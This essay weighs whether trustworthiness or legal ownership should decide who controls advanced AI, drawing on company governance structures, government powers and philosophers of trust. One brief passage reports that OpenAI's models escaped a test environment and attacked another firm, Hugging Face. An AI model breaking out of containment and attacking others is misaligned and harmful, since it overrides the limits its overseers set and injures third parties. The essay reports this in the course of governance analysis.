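# Should trustworthiness or ownership decide who controls advanced AI?

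## Who controls advanced AI today, and what stewardship means

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the more capable ones expected to follow. Private companies build nearly all of them. According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, the research behind such systems began in publicly funded universities, but in 2022 industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked.

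Somebody has to decide when a company should train an advanced AI system, release it, and shut it down, and what limits apply to its use. These decisions affect people who own no shares in the company and cannot vote in the country where it is based. On the usual view, the company's owners decide within the law, either directly or through the managers they appoint. A rival view holds that control over something this powerful should go to whoever can be trusted with it, and that legal ownership is a weak reason for having that control. Its central idea, stewardship, comes from the law and ethics of looking after what belongs to other people.

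In August 2026, for example, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, found that its next model, Astra, was approaching a critical level of skill at cyberattacks, and it paused some of its training and testing. A month earlier, the company had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked another firm, Hugging Face. On 28 August, OpenAI restarted its largest training run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of the company, complains that OpenAI was improvising its safeguards for Astra. Whether or not the complaint is fair, OpenAI itself made the decisions to pause and to restart.

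### Who decides at each company

According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. But a safety committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can overrule that decision and halt the release, and the committee's chair has testified in court that it twice formally asked for a delay. The Foundation also appoints every director of the company and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*.

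Anthropic, which makes Claude, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can appoint and remove four of the seven directors. The seven co-founders hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the choice of the other three directors. It is less clear who would have the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen nothing that explicitly required management to defer to the board on this.

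Google's models are developed within its parent company, Alphabet, so Alphabet's managers and board make the decisions about them. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together control about 52 per cent of Alphabet's votes while owning a much smaller share of the company, according to *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a shareholder proposal on the website of PRI, an investor network.

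Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls more than 61 per cent of its votes, according to PRI's proposal *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)*. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the board opposed a similar proposal against this share structure, arguing that the structure lets directors and managers focus on the long term. The proposal won 26.5 per cent of the vote at the 2026 annual meeting, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, roughly two-thirds of the other votes were in favour.

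Elon Musk merged his AI company, xAI, into his rocket company, SpaceX. He held roughly 85 per cent of SpaceX's votes before it listed its shares in 2026, and according to Mint's *How SpaceX’s IPO cements Elon Musk’s grip on the company*, it is nearly impossible to dismiss him without his support.

At four of the five companies, one founder or a small group of founders can outvote all other shareholders on most questions. OpenAI is formally an exception, but most of its Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they oversee. In *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods’ control over the future*, Whitehead takes the overlap as a sign that operational power lies increasingly with the chief executive. Legal documents establish who has the authority to overrule others, but they are weaker evidence of who will use it.

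### What governments can do

Governments rarely choose which model a company trains next, but they have many ways to influence AI companies. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, lists equity stakes, subsidies, government purchasing, export controls, the allocation of computing power and national-security vetoes, and argues that governments have already begun to nationalise AI through these means.

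The US government controls exports of advanced chips and is a large customer for AI. It has also taken a stake in the chipmaker Intel, and OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving it 5 per cent of the company. State governments have influence too. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware to allow its restructuring in 2025, and Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that they obtained in return. One requires the company's directors to disregard shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security issues. California can also penalise developers under its AI safety law, SB 53, if they break their own published safety frameworks.

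The European Union relies more on general law. Its AI Act lets the European Commission demand that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and fine a developer that refuses. Its new Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, including AI systems, liable for harm without proof of fault. China can act earlier, because its 2023 rules on generative AI require a company whose service could sway public opinion to carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. The Chinese state also steers the building of AI infrastructure as part of its industrial policy.

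Most of these are powers to forbid, punish or pay. A government that can block a release still depends on the company to tell it what the model can do, and it takes no part in planning the next model.

### Ownership and control

Ownership is legal title to a company or an asset, and it includes the rights to use it, sell it and receive income from it. These rights are easy to separate. For example, a landlord who lets a flat gives up the use of it but keeps the rent and the right to sell. Similarly, one person can hold control rights, the power to decide what happens to an asset, while another receives the income.

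In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means showed how far this had gone in American business. They examined who could in practice choose the directors of each of the 200 largest US companies outside finance. In 44 per cent of the companies, no shareholder owned enough stock to choose them. The managers ran the process for collecting scattered shareholders' votes, so in effect they chose their own successors. In another 21 per cent, a minority held control through what Berle and Means called a legal device, such as a pyramid of holding companies or a special class of shares that carried the votes.

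The AI companies have revived the legal device, and Anthropic has taken it close to its limit. The trust holds one share that elects most of the board, and the co-founders hold another, through a joint company, that carries the 50.1 per cent. Neither share brings any right to income, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts the founders' ordinary shares at about 3.2 per cent each after the listing, or somewhat more than a fifth for the seven together. Members of the public who buy Anthropic stock get a claim on the profits and a vote, but they cannot pass a general shareholder motion if the founders oppose it.

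OpenAI has separated ownership from control in a different way. The OpenAI Foundation owned 26 per cent of the company when the restructuring closed, slightly less than Microsoft's 27 per cent, but it appoints the whole board. It holds that power through a special class of share, so it would keep control of the board even if it sold its entire stake. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, raises this as a matter for the US securities regulator.

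Berle and Means argued from their figures that shareholders who had given up control had also weakened their claim that the company should run for their benefit alone. The managers, they added, had done nothing to earn the right to run it for their own benefit either, so the community could insist that the company serve wider interests. An investor can reply that he read the prospectus, paid a price that reflected the missing votes, and gave up only what the contract said. That is a good reply in a dispute between investors and founders, but it doesn't address people who never signed anything, including most of the people advanced AI affects.

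### The vocabulary of stewardship

Suppose an eight-year-old girl inherits a house and some savings, and a court appoints her aunt as guardian of the estate until she comes of age.

The aunt is a *steward* because she holds power over the house for the girl's good and not as her own. The girl is the *beneficiary*. Because the court's order legally requires the aunt to use her powers for the girl, she is also a *trustee* in the broad sense, though lawyers often reserve that word for someone who also holds legal title. She owes the girl a *fiduciary duty*, the duty of loyalty and care that the law imposes on a person with discretion over someone else's interests. Under the duty of loyalty, she may not sell herself the house at a bargain price, and under the duty of care, she must insure it.

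*Trustworthiness* means being competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand. It does not depend on what other people think. If an aunt manages her family's savings, her relatives may suspect her without cause, or trust her even as she loses the money. Trustworthiness also varies with the task. A scrupulous aunt who has never read a lease may be the wrong person to manage a house with tenants.

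*Legitimacy* is the right to make binding decisions for others, which is different from making them well. The court gave the aunt this right. Her neighbour, a retired property manager, might do the job better, but a contract he signed to sell the house would not be binding. *Accountability* means having to answer to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences. The aunt files accounts with the court, which can make her repay a loss or replace her.

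The claim that control of AI should go to the trustworthy makes legitimacy depend at least partly on trustworthiness, because it treats being fit to hold power as part of having a right to it. The neighbour is a difficult case for this claim because he has no right at all until a court gives him one, even though he is fit, perhaps more so than the aunt.

Companies already describe their leaders as stewards. Anthropic's stock-market filing calls its co-founders "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a Reuters report on KSL, and Meta's directors wrote to their shareholders as "stewards of the company". Stewards of a company look after something that belongs to the shareholders, who can read the accounts even if they cannot win a vote. That differs from being stewards of a mission to benefit humanity, who claim to act for everyone, although humanity at large did not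 appoint them and cannot remove them.

The comparison with a guardian is also imperfect because the ownership differs. The girl owns the house, so it is clear that the aunt must act for the girl's good, and at eighteen the girl can take over and check the accounts. But companies legally own AI models and the data centres that run them. Anyone who says that the people in control are only stewards therefore has to show that power over other people's lives differs from ownership of a machine, and that nobody may hold such power except on those people's behalf.

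### Three versions of the thesis

The claim that trustworthiness should decide who controls advanced AI has three versions. The replacement version gives control to the best steward available, regardless of who owns the AI. The condition version lets owners keep control as long as they meet a standard, much as the owners of a bank must satisfy a regulator that they are fit to run it. The mildest version treats trustworthiness as one consideration to weigh alongside property, consent, expertise and the downsides of transferring control.

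Suppose a founder holds 60 per cent of the votes in an AI company and is honest and competent by any reasonable test, but a foundation would do the job slightly better. Under the replacement version, control should move to the foundation. Under the condition version, the founder should keep control because he meets the standard for trustworthiness. Under the mildest version, the answer depends on how much better the foundation would be and how much harm it would do to upset a settled arrangement. If the founder had lied to his own board about safety tests, he would have a weaker claim to control under both the replacement and condition versions. Even under the mildest version, his defenders would need a strong argument based on something other than his character.

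The replacement version also requires more knowledge than the condition version. Somebody must rank all the candidates and have the authority to impose the ranking on people who disagree with it. The condition version needs only a minimum standard and a body that can apply it. Courts commonly take a similar approach to guardians. They appoint the person named in the parents' will unless someone shows that person to be unfit, without looking for the best possible guardian. Even so, a minimum standard for controlling advanced AI would have to cover abilities that nobody has yet had much chance to observe.

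There are five competing positions on who should control advanced AI. They differ as much on who can take away the right to decide as on where that right comes from.

| Position | Who decides | On what ground | Who can remove them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stewards by trustworthiness | The people or bodies most fit to hold the power | They are the likeliest to use it well | Whoever has authority to judge their fitness; supporters have to say who that is |
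| Company control | The founders, directors and managers of the company that built the system | Legal title, agreements with investors, and knowledge of the system | Whoever holds most of the votes, in some companies the founder himself |
| Independent trustees | Trustees with no financial stake in the company | A legal duty to a stated purpose | Depends on the founding documents: other trustees, a court, or a large majority of shareholders |
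| Public ownership | A government or public body that owns the system or the company | It acts for citizens, who bear the risks and should share the gains | Voters, through the government they elect |
| Public consent | Whoever the affected public authorises | The agreement of the people whom the decisions bind | The same public, by a vote or another fixed procedure |

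## The case for choosing stewards by trustworthiness

The case against letting ownership decide starts from the way the law treats other people who hold power over someone else's life. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Whoever controls advanced AI has discretionary power over the basic interests of people outside the company, such as their safety and their livelihoods.
2. The things that win ownership of an AI company, namely capital, speed and an appetite for risk, are no evidence of fitness for that kind of power.
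3. Elsewhere, the law gives discretionary power over other people's basic interests on grounds of fitness and loyalty, as it does with guardians, trustees and judges.
4. Therefore, unless advanced AI differs in some way that matters, legal title alone should not settle who controls it.

The argument supports only the mildest version of the thesis and the version that makes trustworthiness a condition of control, since an owner who met the standard could keep control. The version that replaces ownership with trustworthiness needs a further premise, that control should go to the fittest candidate and not just to a fit one. The law of guardians gives that premise little support because it sets only a minimum standard.

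### Discretionary power over strangers

Discretionary power is the power to decide by one's own judgement where no rule fixes the answer. It is central to the philosopher Annette Baier's account of trust in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), on which trusting someone means letting them look after something you care about and leaving them some say in how they do it. Even a child sent to post a letter has some discretion. He may find the postbox sealed, and his parent trusts him to bring the letter home instead of leaving it on the ledge. Discretion makes help worth having but also dangerous, because a surgeon or a plumber who abuses it can pass off the damage as an honest mistake.

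OpenAI's leaders used discretion of this kind when they paused work on Astra and later restarted their largest training run. The owners of carmakers and drug companies have less discretion, so their control is a weak precedent for AI, even though strangers' lives also depend on their decisions. A drug company cannot normally sell a new medicine until a regulator has accepted the evidence from its trials, and safety rules for cars cover brakes and seat belts in detail. Nobody can yet write equally detailed rules for advanced AI, because nobody knows what the next model will be able to do. If regulators learn to write them, the first premise will weaken, and it will matter less who controls AI.

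The premise also covers only some of what an AI company does. Decisions about training, release, safeguards and shutdown may greatly affect a stranger's safety, but the choice of a new office does not. The argument is therefore about who controls the decisions that affect safety, and is no reason to take the rest of the business away from its owners.

Appiah (2017), in *Trust and Entrustment*, separates entrusting, which is an act, from trusting, which is an attitude. I can entrust my car keys to someone I don't trust, perhaps because we both need the car to arrive safely. Most people affected by advanced AI never agreed to entrust anything to its developers and haven't formed a view of them. Baier describes people under unjust systems who must leave what they value exposed, and so act as if they trusted those with power over it. People outside the AI companies are in a similar but milder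 position.

### What success in business shows

The second premise is too strong. Building an advanced AI system takes competence, and competence is part of trustworthiness. A founder who has raised billions has also persuaded investors who had good reason to check his claims. But investors mainly want to know whether they will make money, and a founder who is scrupulous with them can still be careless with everyone else. Willingness to take risks is a virtue in someone who stakes his own savings, but it may count against him when strangers would bear the loss.

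A more defensible premise is that commercial success is good evidence of technical and managerial ability but weak evidence that someone is honest with outsiders or cares about them. That is enough for the argument, since guardians and judges need more than ability.

*Trusting AI is hard*, a 2026 opinion column in The Brussels Times that draws on a critical profile in *The New Yorker*, recounts how colleagues accused Sam Altman of bypassing safety protocols and how OpenAI tried to fire him in November 2023. He was back in under a week, with support from Microsoft, lawyers and advisers. The column is hostile to Altman and reports accusations rather than findings. But the episode supports the weaker premise whether or not the accusations were true, because the contest ended before anyone could have investigated them thoroughly. That Altman's allies had the power to restore him is little evidence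 of his fitness either way.

### The missing court

The third premise needs qualifying too. Many American states elect judges, someone who sets up a private trust can choose almost any adult as trustee, and parents get power over a child without passing a test. In these cases, fitness is mostly a minimum requirement. People gain power through an election, a deed or a birth, and lose it if they prove seriously unfit.

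Parents look like the closest parallel to founders, since both claim authority over something they brought into being. Baier explains that a child can usually rely on her parents because what is good for her is also good for them. Founders also share some interests with the public, such as avoiding a catastrophe, but they can still gain from a release whose risks fall mainly on other people. And although founders made the system, they did not make the people it affects, so even a strong claim to the system would not give them parental authority over anyone.

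A more serious difficulty is that guardians and trustees answer to a court, as the aunt does for her niece's house, and most judges can be overruled on appeal. Courts can accept a merely adequate guardian because they can correct a bad choice. No court supervises an AI developer's decisions in the same way, so a steward of advanced AI could have a guardian's powers without that supervision.

Brennan (2000), in *Trust, Adjudication and the Quis Custodiet Problem*, treats the question of who guards the guardians as central to designing institutions. He quotes David Hume's maxim that, when we design a constitution's checks and balances, "every man ought to be supposed a knave". On Hume's view, there is little point in searching for good stewards, because a sound constitution should work even when bad people fill the posts.

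Supporters of the thesis can answer that the lack of a supervising court is just as much a problem for company control. Owning shares doesn't make a founder any safer if he holds a majority of the votes and no one supervises him. Supporters can also accept the difficulty and propose giving a public body the power to inspect a steward's decisions and replace the steward. This makes the proposal more demanding, because the public body must also be fit for its role.

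They can also answer Hume with one of Baier's examples. She imagines a husband who leaves the care of his children to his wife and then concludes that only fear of punishment keeps her to her duties. If he has any sense, Baier writes, he will cut her discretion to almost nothing, because she could use whatever remained to work against him. A regulator who assumes that every developer is a knave should likewise try to leave developers no discretion, but nobody yet knows how to write rules that would do this for advanced AI. Some discretion will therefore remain, and the character of whoever holds it will matter. I find this argument more persuasive than the analogy with guardians, though it depends on being able to judge character in advance, and whether we can do that has to be settled by evidence.

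### What counts as trustworthy

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers broadly agree that trustworthy people are competent and willing to do what others trust them to do. They disagree about whether trustworthy people must also be willing for the right reasons.

Baier thinks motives matter because trusting someone means relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours set their clocks by his regular habits. If he had slept in one day, they would have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his routine rather than his good will.

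Russell Hardin's *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002) gives self-interest a larger role. On his "encapsulated interest" account, I have reason to think you trustworthy if you value our continuing relationship, because that gives you a self-interested reason to take my interests seriously. A shopkeeper who depends on regular customers has this kind of reason not to cheat them.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill judges trustworthiness by honesty, competence and reliability. *Trust, Trustworthiness and Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) says people should assess these qualities in specific, relevant matters, and warns against simply aiming for more trust. Bernie Madoff's investors, for example, trusted him for almost two decades while he defrauded them.

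Katherine Hawley defines trustworthiness as avoiding unfulfilled commitments, which takes caution in making commitments as well as diligence in keeping them. Her chapter *Trustworthiness* allows that someone can meet this standard whatever their motives. A trustworthy person also doesn't have to satisfy everyone who counts on them. In *How To Be Trustworthy*, Hawley (2020) points out that trust can be an unwelcome burden, and that people often wrongly call someone untrustworthy for refusing it.

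### The developer that promises little

A hypothetical developer publicly promises to test every model for its ability to help build biological weapons and to send the results to the government before release. It has always kept both promises. It has made no promises about cyberattacks, surveillance or when it would stop training, and it says so to anyone who asks.

On Hawley's account, this developer is trustworthy so far because it has no unfulfilled commitments. It would be less trustworthy if it promised to keep every future model under control without knowing how. But Hawley also says that through work and friendship, people take on meta-commitments, which are commitments to make further commitments later. A developer that has told the public it exists to benefit humanity may owe them a promise about cyberattacks. It is harder to say why a developer that has only ever claimed to be a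 business would owe one, so a developer with a humbler mission would, oddly, have less to live up to.

O'Neill's three tests have to be applied to each subject separately. The developer has shown that it is honest and reliable about biological weapons, and presumably competent at testing for them. Its record is almost no evidence of how it would handle a model that is good at breaking into computers. Its openness about the gaps counts in its favour but doesn't fill them.

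On Hardin's account, whether a developer is trustworthy depends on who is trusting it. The developer wants to keep dealing with its government and its largest customers, so it has reason to consider their interests. It may have no such reason to consider a farmer in a country where it sells nothing, even if a cyberattack using its model could cut off his electricity. Farrell (2004), in *Trust, Distrust, and Power*, also reports Hardin's view that trust does not apply when one person holds a gun to another's head, since the gunman can be certain what the other will do. A government that could close the developer at once might likewise have little need to trust it.

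Baier would want to know why the developer promises so little. It may be silent about surveillance because it doesn't yet know what it could honestly guarantee, or because it hopes to sell surveillance tools. Baier's test for a morally decent trust relationship is that it should survive each side's learning what the other relies on. If the developer relies on the public not noticing how little it has promised, the relationship fails this test. Baier allows exceptions, such as national security, where the public may properly remain ignorant of some things.

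Hawley's account alone cannot support the case for stewardship, because stewards make decisions that no rule or promise has settled, and a developer could pass her test by promising almost nothing about them. O'Neill's tests of competence, honesty and reliability work better if someone applies them to these decisions. But a developer could pass those tests and still consistently put its own profits first and say so openly. A steward also needs something like Baier's good will, or at least a firm disposition to give weight to the interests of people who can offer nothing in return.

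Outsiders will find it hard to verify a developer's good will, but they can check whether it kept its promises. A practical standard might therefore require developers to make specific promises about the most dangerous decisions. California can penalize a company for breaking its own safety framework, but this power does not by itself ensure that the framework contains worthwhile promises.

### Judgement in place of instructions

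Even if the public could find a trustworthy steward, it might still prefer to give the steward instructions, perhaps by voting on which models to release. Edmund Burke gave the classic argument against this in his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, just after the city had elected him to Parliament. A fellow member had said that voters should be able to bind their representatives with instructions. Burke replied that a representative should give great weight to his constituents' wishes and always prefer their interest to his own, but that he betrays them if he sacrifices his judgement to their opinion.

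Burke argued that law-making is a matter of reason, so it makes no sense to decide before hearing the discussion, or to leave the decision to people three hundred miles from the debate. He also said that a member of Parliament should serve the whole nation, even when Bristol's local interest pointed the other way.

The first of these reasons applies quite well to decisions about advanced AI. A test may reveal a dangerous ability the night before a planned release, and voters who agreed on an instruction six months earlier would not have known about it. The duty to the whole nation also supports the case for stewards, since a developer's decisions affect far more people than its customers and shareholders.

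But Burke was defending his independence in an office that voters had already given him. He called his judgement "a trust from Providence", for which he was answerable, and did not claim that good judgement entitled him to the seat. Voters still decided who held it. An editor's note to *Mr. Edmund Burke's Speech to the Electors of Bristol* says that his independence caused so much discontent that he clearly could not win in 1780. He withdrew from the poll and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham, so Bristol could remove him as its member but not keep him out of Parliament. His argument supports letting a steward act against public opinion, but it does not answer the objection that fitness alone gives nobody a right to rule.

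### "Trustworthy command" in AI safety

A similar idea appears in the work of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI. *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a draft from 2017, discusses what a project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would need. AGI is AI with broadly human-level abilities across many kinds of work.

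In the discussion below the document, Rob Bensinger of MIRI quotes the institute's 2017 strategy, which lists "trustworthy command" among the conditions for an adequate project. The others include strong security, a commitment to the common good, sufficient resources and heavy priority for alignment (making an AI system act as intended). MIRI also wanted the project to have a large enough lead to spend substantial time on safety. It did not believe any project at the time met all the conditions.

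The list sensibly separates trustworthy command from commitment to the common good, since a project could have admirable aims and a leader who ignores bad news, or a careful leader working for a narrow group. Resources are also on the list, so money counts as something a project needs, but it doesn't determine who should command the project.

MIRI's reasons were about consequences. It expected alignment to be very hard and thought the people in command would have to choose caution when speed was tempting. It also wanted the first AGI systems to carry out only a restricted set of scientific and engineering tasks to end the period of acute danger, so that humanity could then take its time over the long-term future. MIRI warned that anyone who rushed to lock in one idea of the best future would probably make catastrophic mistakes.

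In Baier's example of why such limits matter, a babysitter decides that the nursery would look better in purple and starts painting it. He has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind his intentions. The leaders of an AGI project who went on to redesign society would make the same mistake on a much larger scale. Yet even the restricted task is enormous, since it means using AI to protect the whole world from other AI. "Trustworthy command" is a sensible condition to place on a project with that much power, but meeting it would not authorise the project to take on the task.

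### Persons or institutions?

Anthropic's description of its co-founders as especially equipped to be stewards covers only those seven people, who will all retire or die one day. Somebody will still have to decide what the company's models may do after that. The soundness of the institution also matters, because an institution can hide information from a trustworthy person or catch a dishonest employee.

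Baier's account allows for trust in "artificial" persons such as firms and nations. Hawley is more doubtful that the idea carries over, arguing in *Trustworthy groups and organisations* (2017) that the difference between trustworthiness and mere reliability matters less for collectives than for individuals. A patient may care whether a friend visits her out of affection or habit, but from the hospital she mainly wants the right treatment. Clark (2024), in a doctoral thesis, argues that a business itself can be trustworthy, and bases one form of this trustworthiness on an obligation that arises when someone offers her reliability to others as a reason. An AI company that wins customers by advertising its caution might have such an obligation.

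The stewardship argument can survive even if Hawley is right, because its supporters can ask for reliable institutions and keep talk of good will for the people inside them. But past reliability is a limited guide when a company faces a decision that nobody has faced before, so supporters also need to know how the institution handles surprises. O'Neill suggests looking at the institution's culture. She distinguishes corrupt cultures from those that merely comply with the law, and both from good cultures, in which people check whether the organisation is meeting its standards and speak up when it isn't. If an engineer finds a serious fault the night before a launch, managers at a merely compliant company may ask whether the law requires a delay. In a good culture, the engineer can expect her managers to investigate even if the law doesn't require one.

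Outsiders will struggle to judge either the people or the culture. On Hardin's account, trusting someone requires some knowledge of their interests. *Finding Trust in Government* quotes his conclusion that most people in a large modern country cannot trust their government in this sense. Most citizens know no more about the directors of an AI company than about their government, so they have to depend on records, inspections and people with the authority to demand answers. An institution can provide these for longer than a founder can.

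Choosing stewards by trustworthiness requires trustworthy institutions first, because the power will outlast anyone who holds it, but it also requires trustworthy people, because rules cannot settle every judgement in advance. Control should belong to an office with a written remit, a supervisor and a procedure for replacing whoever holds it. Each new holder should have to pass the tests of character, since a founder who passes them today gives no assurance about whoever controls his votes after him.

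## The case for leaving control with the companies that build it

Defenders of company control can agree that somebody must have discretion over advanced AI, and that whoever has it should be competent and honest. But they deny that anyone outside the company has a better claim to it. The company made the system, its owners lose money if the system fails, and rivals can take its customers if it behaves badly. In practice, only a government would have the power to take control away from the company, and many of these defenders fear governments more than they fear the company's founders.

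### The claim to what one has made

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke gave the classic argument for owning what one makes. He argued that each person owns himself and therefore his labour, so a man who gathers apples in a wood that belongs to nobody mixes his labour with them and makes them his. The man doesn't need permission, because he would starve if he had to wait for all mankind to agree. An AI developer could similarly argue that it can't wait for the consent of everyone its models might affect.

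At an AI company, though, engineers do the labour and shareholders own the result. Locke accepted this kind of arrangement, since he counted the turf his servant cut as his own. Robert Nozick gave a fuller answer in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), arguing that people are entitled to whatever they acquired justly or received from its owner by voluntary transfer. The engineers sold their work, the chipmakers sold their chips, and the investors bought their shares. On Nozick's view, it doesn't matter that someone else would make better use of the result. His theory therefore contradicts the version of the stewardship thesis that gives control to the fittest candidate.

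But Nozick also limits what owners may do. I can leave my knife where I like, he says, but not in your chest. Likewise, a company that owns a model may stop others from taking it but may not injure people with it. This limit is easy to apply to a stabbing, but harder to apply to a release that will probably hurt nobody and might hurt millions. Nozick considered forbidding people from taking risks they could not afford to pay for, but he worried that a society with this rule would hardly be free, because so many ordinary acts carry some risk.

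Locke added a condition, now known as the Lockean proviso, that anyone who takes something as property must leave "enough, and as good" for others. Nozick took this to mean that taking ownership of something must not make anyone else worse off. On this reading, a man who takes the only water hole in a desert may not charge whatever he likes for a drink, but a researcher who makes a new drug from plentiful chemicals may set any price, because without him the patients would have had no drug.

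AI developers are mostly in the researcher's position, because training a model on a web page doesn't use the page up, and rivals can train on it too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence, fences it off, and sells the water. Ball uses the story to show how absurd it would be to hold the finder liable for everything that intelligent beings do afterwards, but it also illustrates the proviso, because the fence is much easier to justify if there are other springs nearby. AI currently meets that condition, since several companies have comparable models. A company's claim would weaken if it gained a lasting lead and used it to shut the others out, or if it bought up most of the scarce chips and electricity. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO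 Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* puts Anthropic's commitments for computing capacity alone at more than $600 billion.

### Whether training data gives the public a claim

AI models learn from vast amounts of text and images that other people made. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies and says that AI was "built on our collective intelligence". *No One Can Control the Future*, from the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes him and replies that "influence does not create ownership" and that "use does not equal debt".

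The reply is largely right about ownership. A novelist who learned her craft from the books in a public library doesn't owe the town a share of her copyright. If a company copies books unlawfully, their authors have a claim against it, but only for compensation. Anthropic settled such a case with authors for $1.5 billion and gave them no votes. It was partly funding the settlement from its own resources, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*.

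Even so, the argument about training data weakens the company's moral claim. Nozick asked why mixing their labour with something should give a person the whole thing rather than just the value they added. He asked whether someone who pours a can of tomato juice into the sea comes to own the sea or just wastes the juice. A model's value comes partly from its builders and partly from the generations of writers whose work it was trained on, so the builders' labour may not entitle them to all of it.

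That is a better argument for sharing the income than for sharing control. A woman who posted recipes online for ten years may deserve a tiny share of the profits, but her recipes give her no special standing to decide whether a model is safe to release. The people with the strongest claim to a say in that decision are those the release could harm, including people who have never written anything.

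### Control and who bears the loss

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart's *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986) makes the economic case precise. No contract can cover everything that might happen, so someone must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. Grossman and Hart call this the *residual right of control*, which is close to what Baier called discretion, and they define owning an asset as having that right over it.

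"The Costs and Benefits of Ownership" (Grossman and Hart, 1986) argues that the right to decide whatever a contract leaves open should go to the party whose investment matters most to the asset's value. Otherwise, that party will invest too little, for fear that the other side will exploit the gaps in the contract. For example, an insurance agent should own the list of clients when keeping them depends heavily on the agent's effort. If the insurer owned the list, the agent would have less reason to look after clients whom the insurer could later give to somebody else. An AI company can argue that it is in the agent's position, since nobody would spend $100 billion on data centres if an outside body could later decide what to do with them.

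A related argument is that whoever bears the gains and losses from a decision should make it, because they have a reason to weigh both. An owner loses customers by releasing a faulty model and loses sales by delaying a good one. An official with no money at stake may find it safer to keep delaying.

But Grossman and Hart analysed two parties who sign a contract with each other, not outsiders whose losses may never appear in the company's accounts. The argument about gains and losses also fits a sole owner better than a company like Anthropic, where the co-founders' decisions mostly risk other people's money.

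### Rival owners as a check

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer argues against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing. He sees markets as a process of discovery, in which firms try competing ideas and customers find out which ones work. A government that part-owned the AI companies would have to choose which firms to support and which technical approaches to develop. Thierer says that broad taxes or generally applicable regulations would deal with people's concerns more sensibly than government control would.

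Reason adds that power that looks permanent often fades. In the 2010s, politicians worried that Facebook had become too central to public life to leave in private hands, and in 2019 Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed treating the big technology companies as "platform utilities". But the share of American teenagers using Facebook fell from 71 per cent in 2014–15 to 32 per cent in 2022. The magazine suggests that regulating Facebook as a utility might have made its dominance permanent.

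This is a fair warning against designing institutions around today's leading companies. But Zuckerberg still controls Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, even though teenagers left Facebook. Those teenagers were also free to leave, whereas a hospital that loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have been a customer of the company whose model the attackers used.

Competition protects people from overcharging much better than from haste, and it can also push companies towards the risks it is supposed to check. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that competitive pressure pushes it to keep releasing more capable models, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns AI Could Pose 'Existential Risks to Humanity'*. On the day the company listed its shares, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary"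 to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. But the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does too.

### Private oversight with a public licence

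Ball wants to keep companies in charge while giving them a reason to accept supervision. He distrusts a single government regulator, partly because the companies would know more than it did and might win it over. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and other professions that AI threatens would also lobby it to hold the technology back. His alternative has seven steps:

1. A legislature sets up a government commission to license private oversight bodies, which must show technical and legal competence and independence from the industry.
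2. AI developers can choose to join one of these bodies, which certifies that they meet its published standards and audits them once a year.
3. In return, nobody can sue a certified developer in tort (the law of wrongful harm) over damage that users cause by misusing its models.
4. The commission regularly audits the oversight bodies and decides whether to renew their licences.
5. A developer loses the protection if it has been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.
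6. An oversight body can also withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
7. The commission can revoke the licence of a negligent oversight body, and every developer which that body certified then loses its protection.

The last step is meant to prevent a race to the bottom. If all the developers chose the most lenient body and one of them caused a disaster, the rest could lose their protection.

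The protection covers only misuse by users. Ball compares such misuse to telephone fraud, whose victims cannot sue the phone company. If a model escaped from a company's own systems and harmed someone, the victim could still sue, so OpenAI would have had no protection for its models' attack on Hugging Face. Ball also thinks courts are a poor way to set standards for AI, because untrained juries would write the first rules and lawyers' fees and other costs consume about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases.

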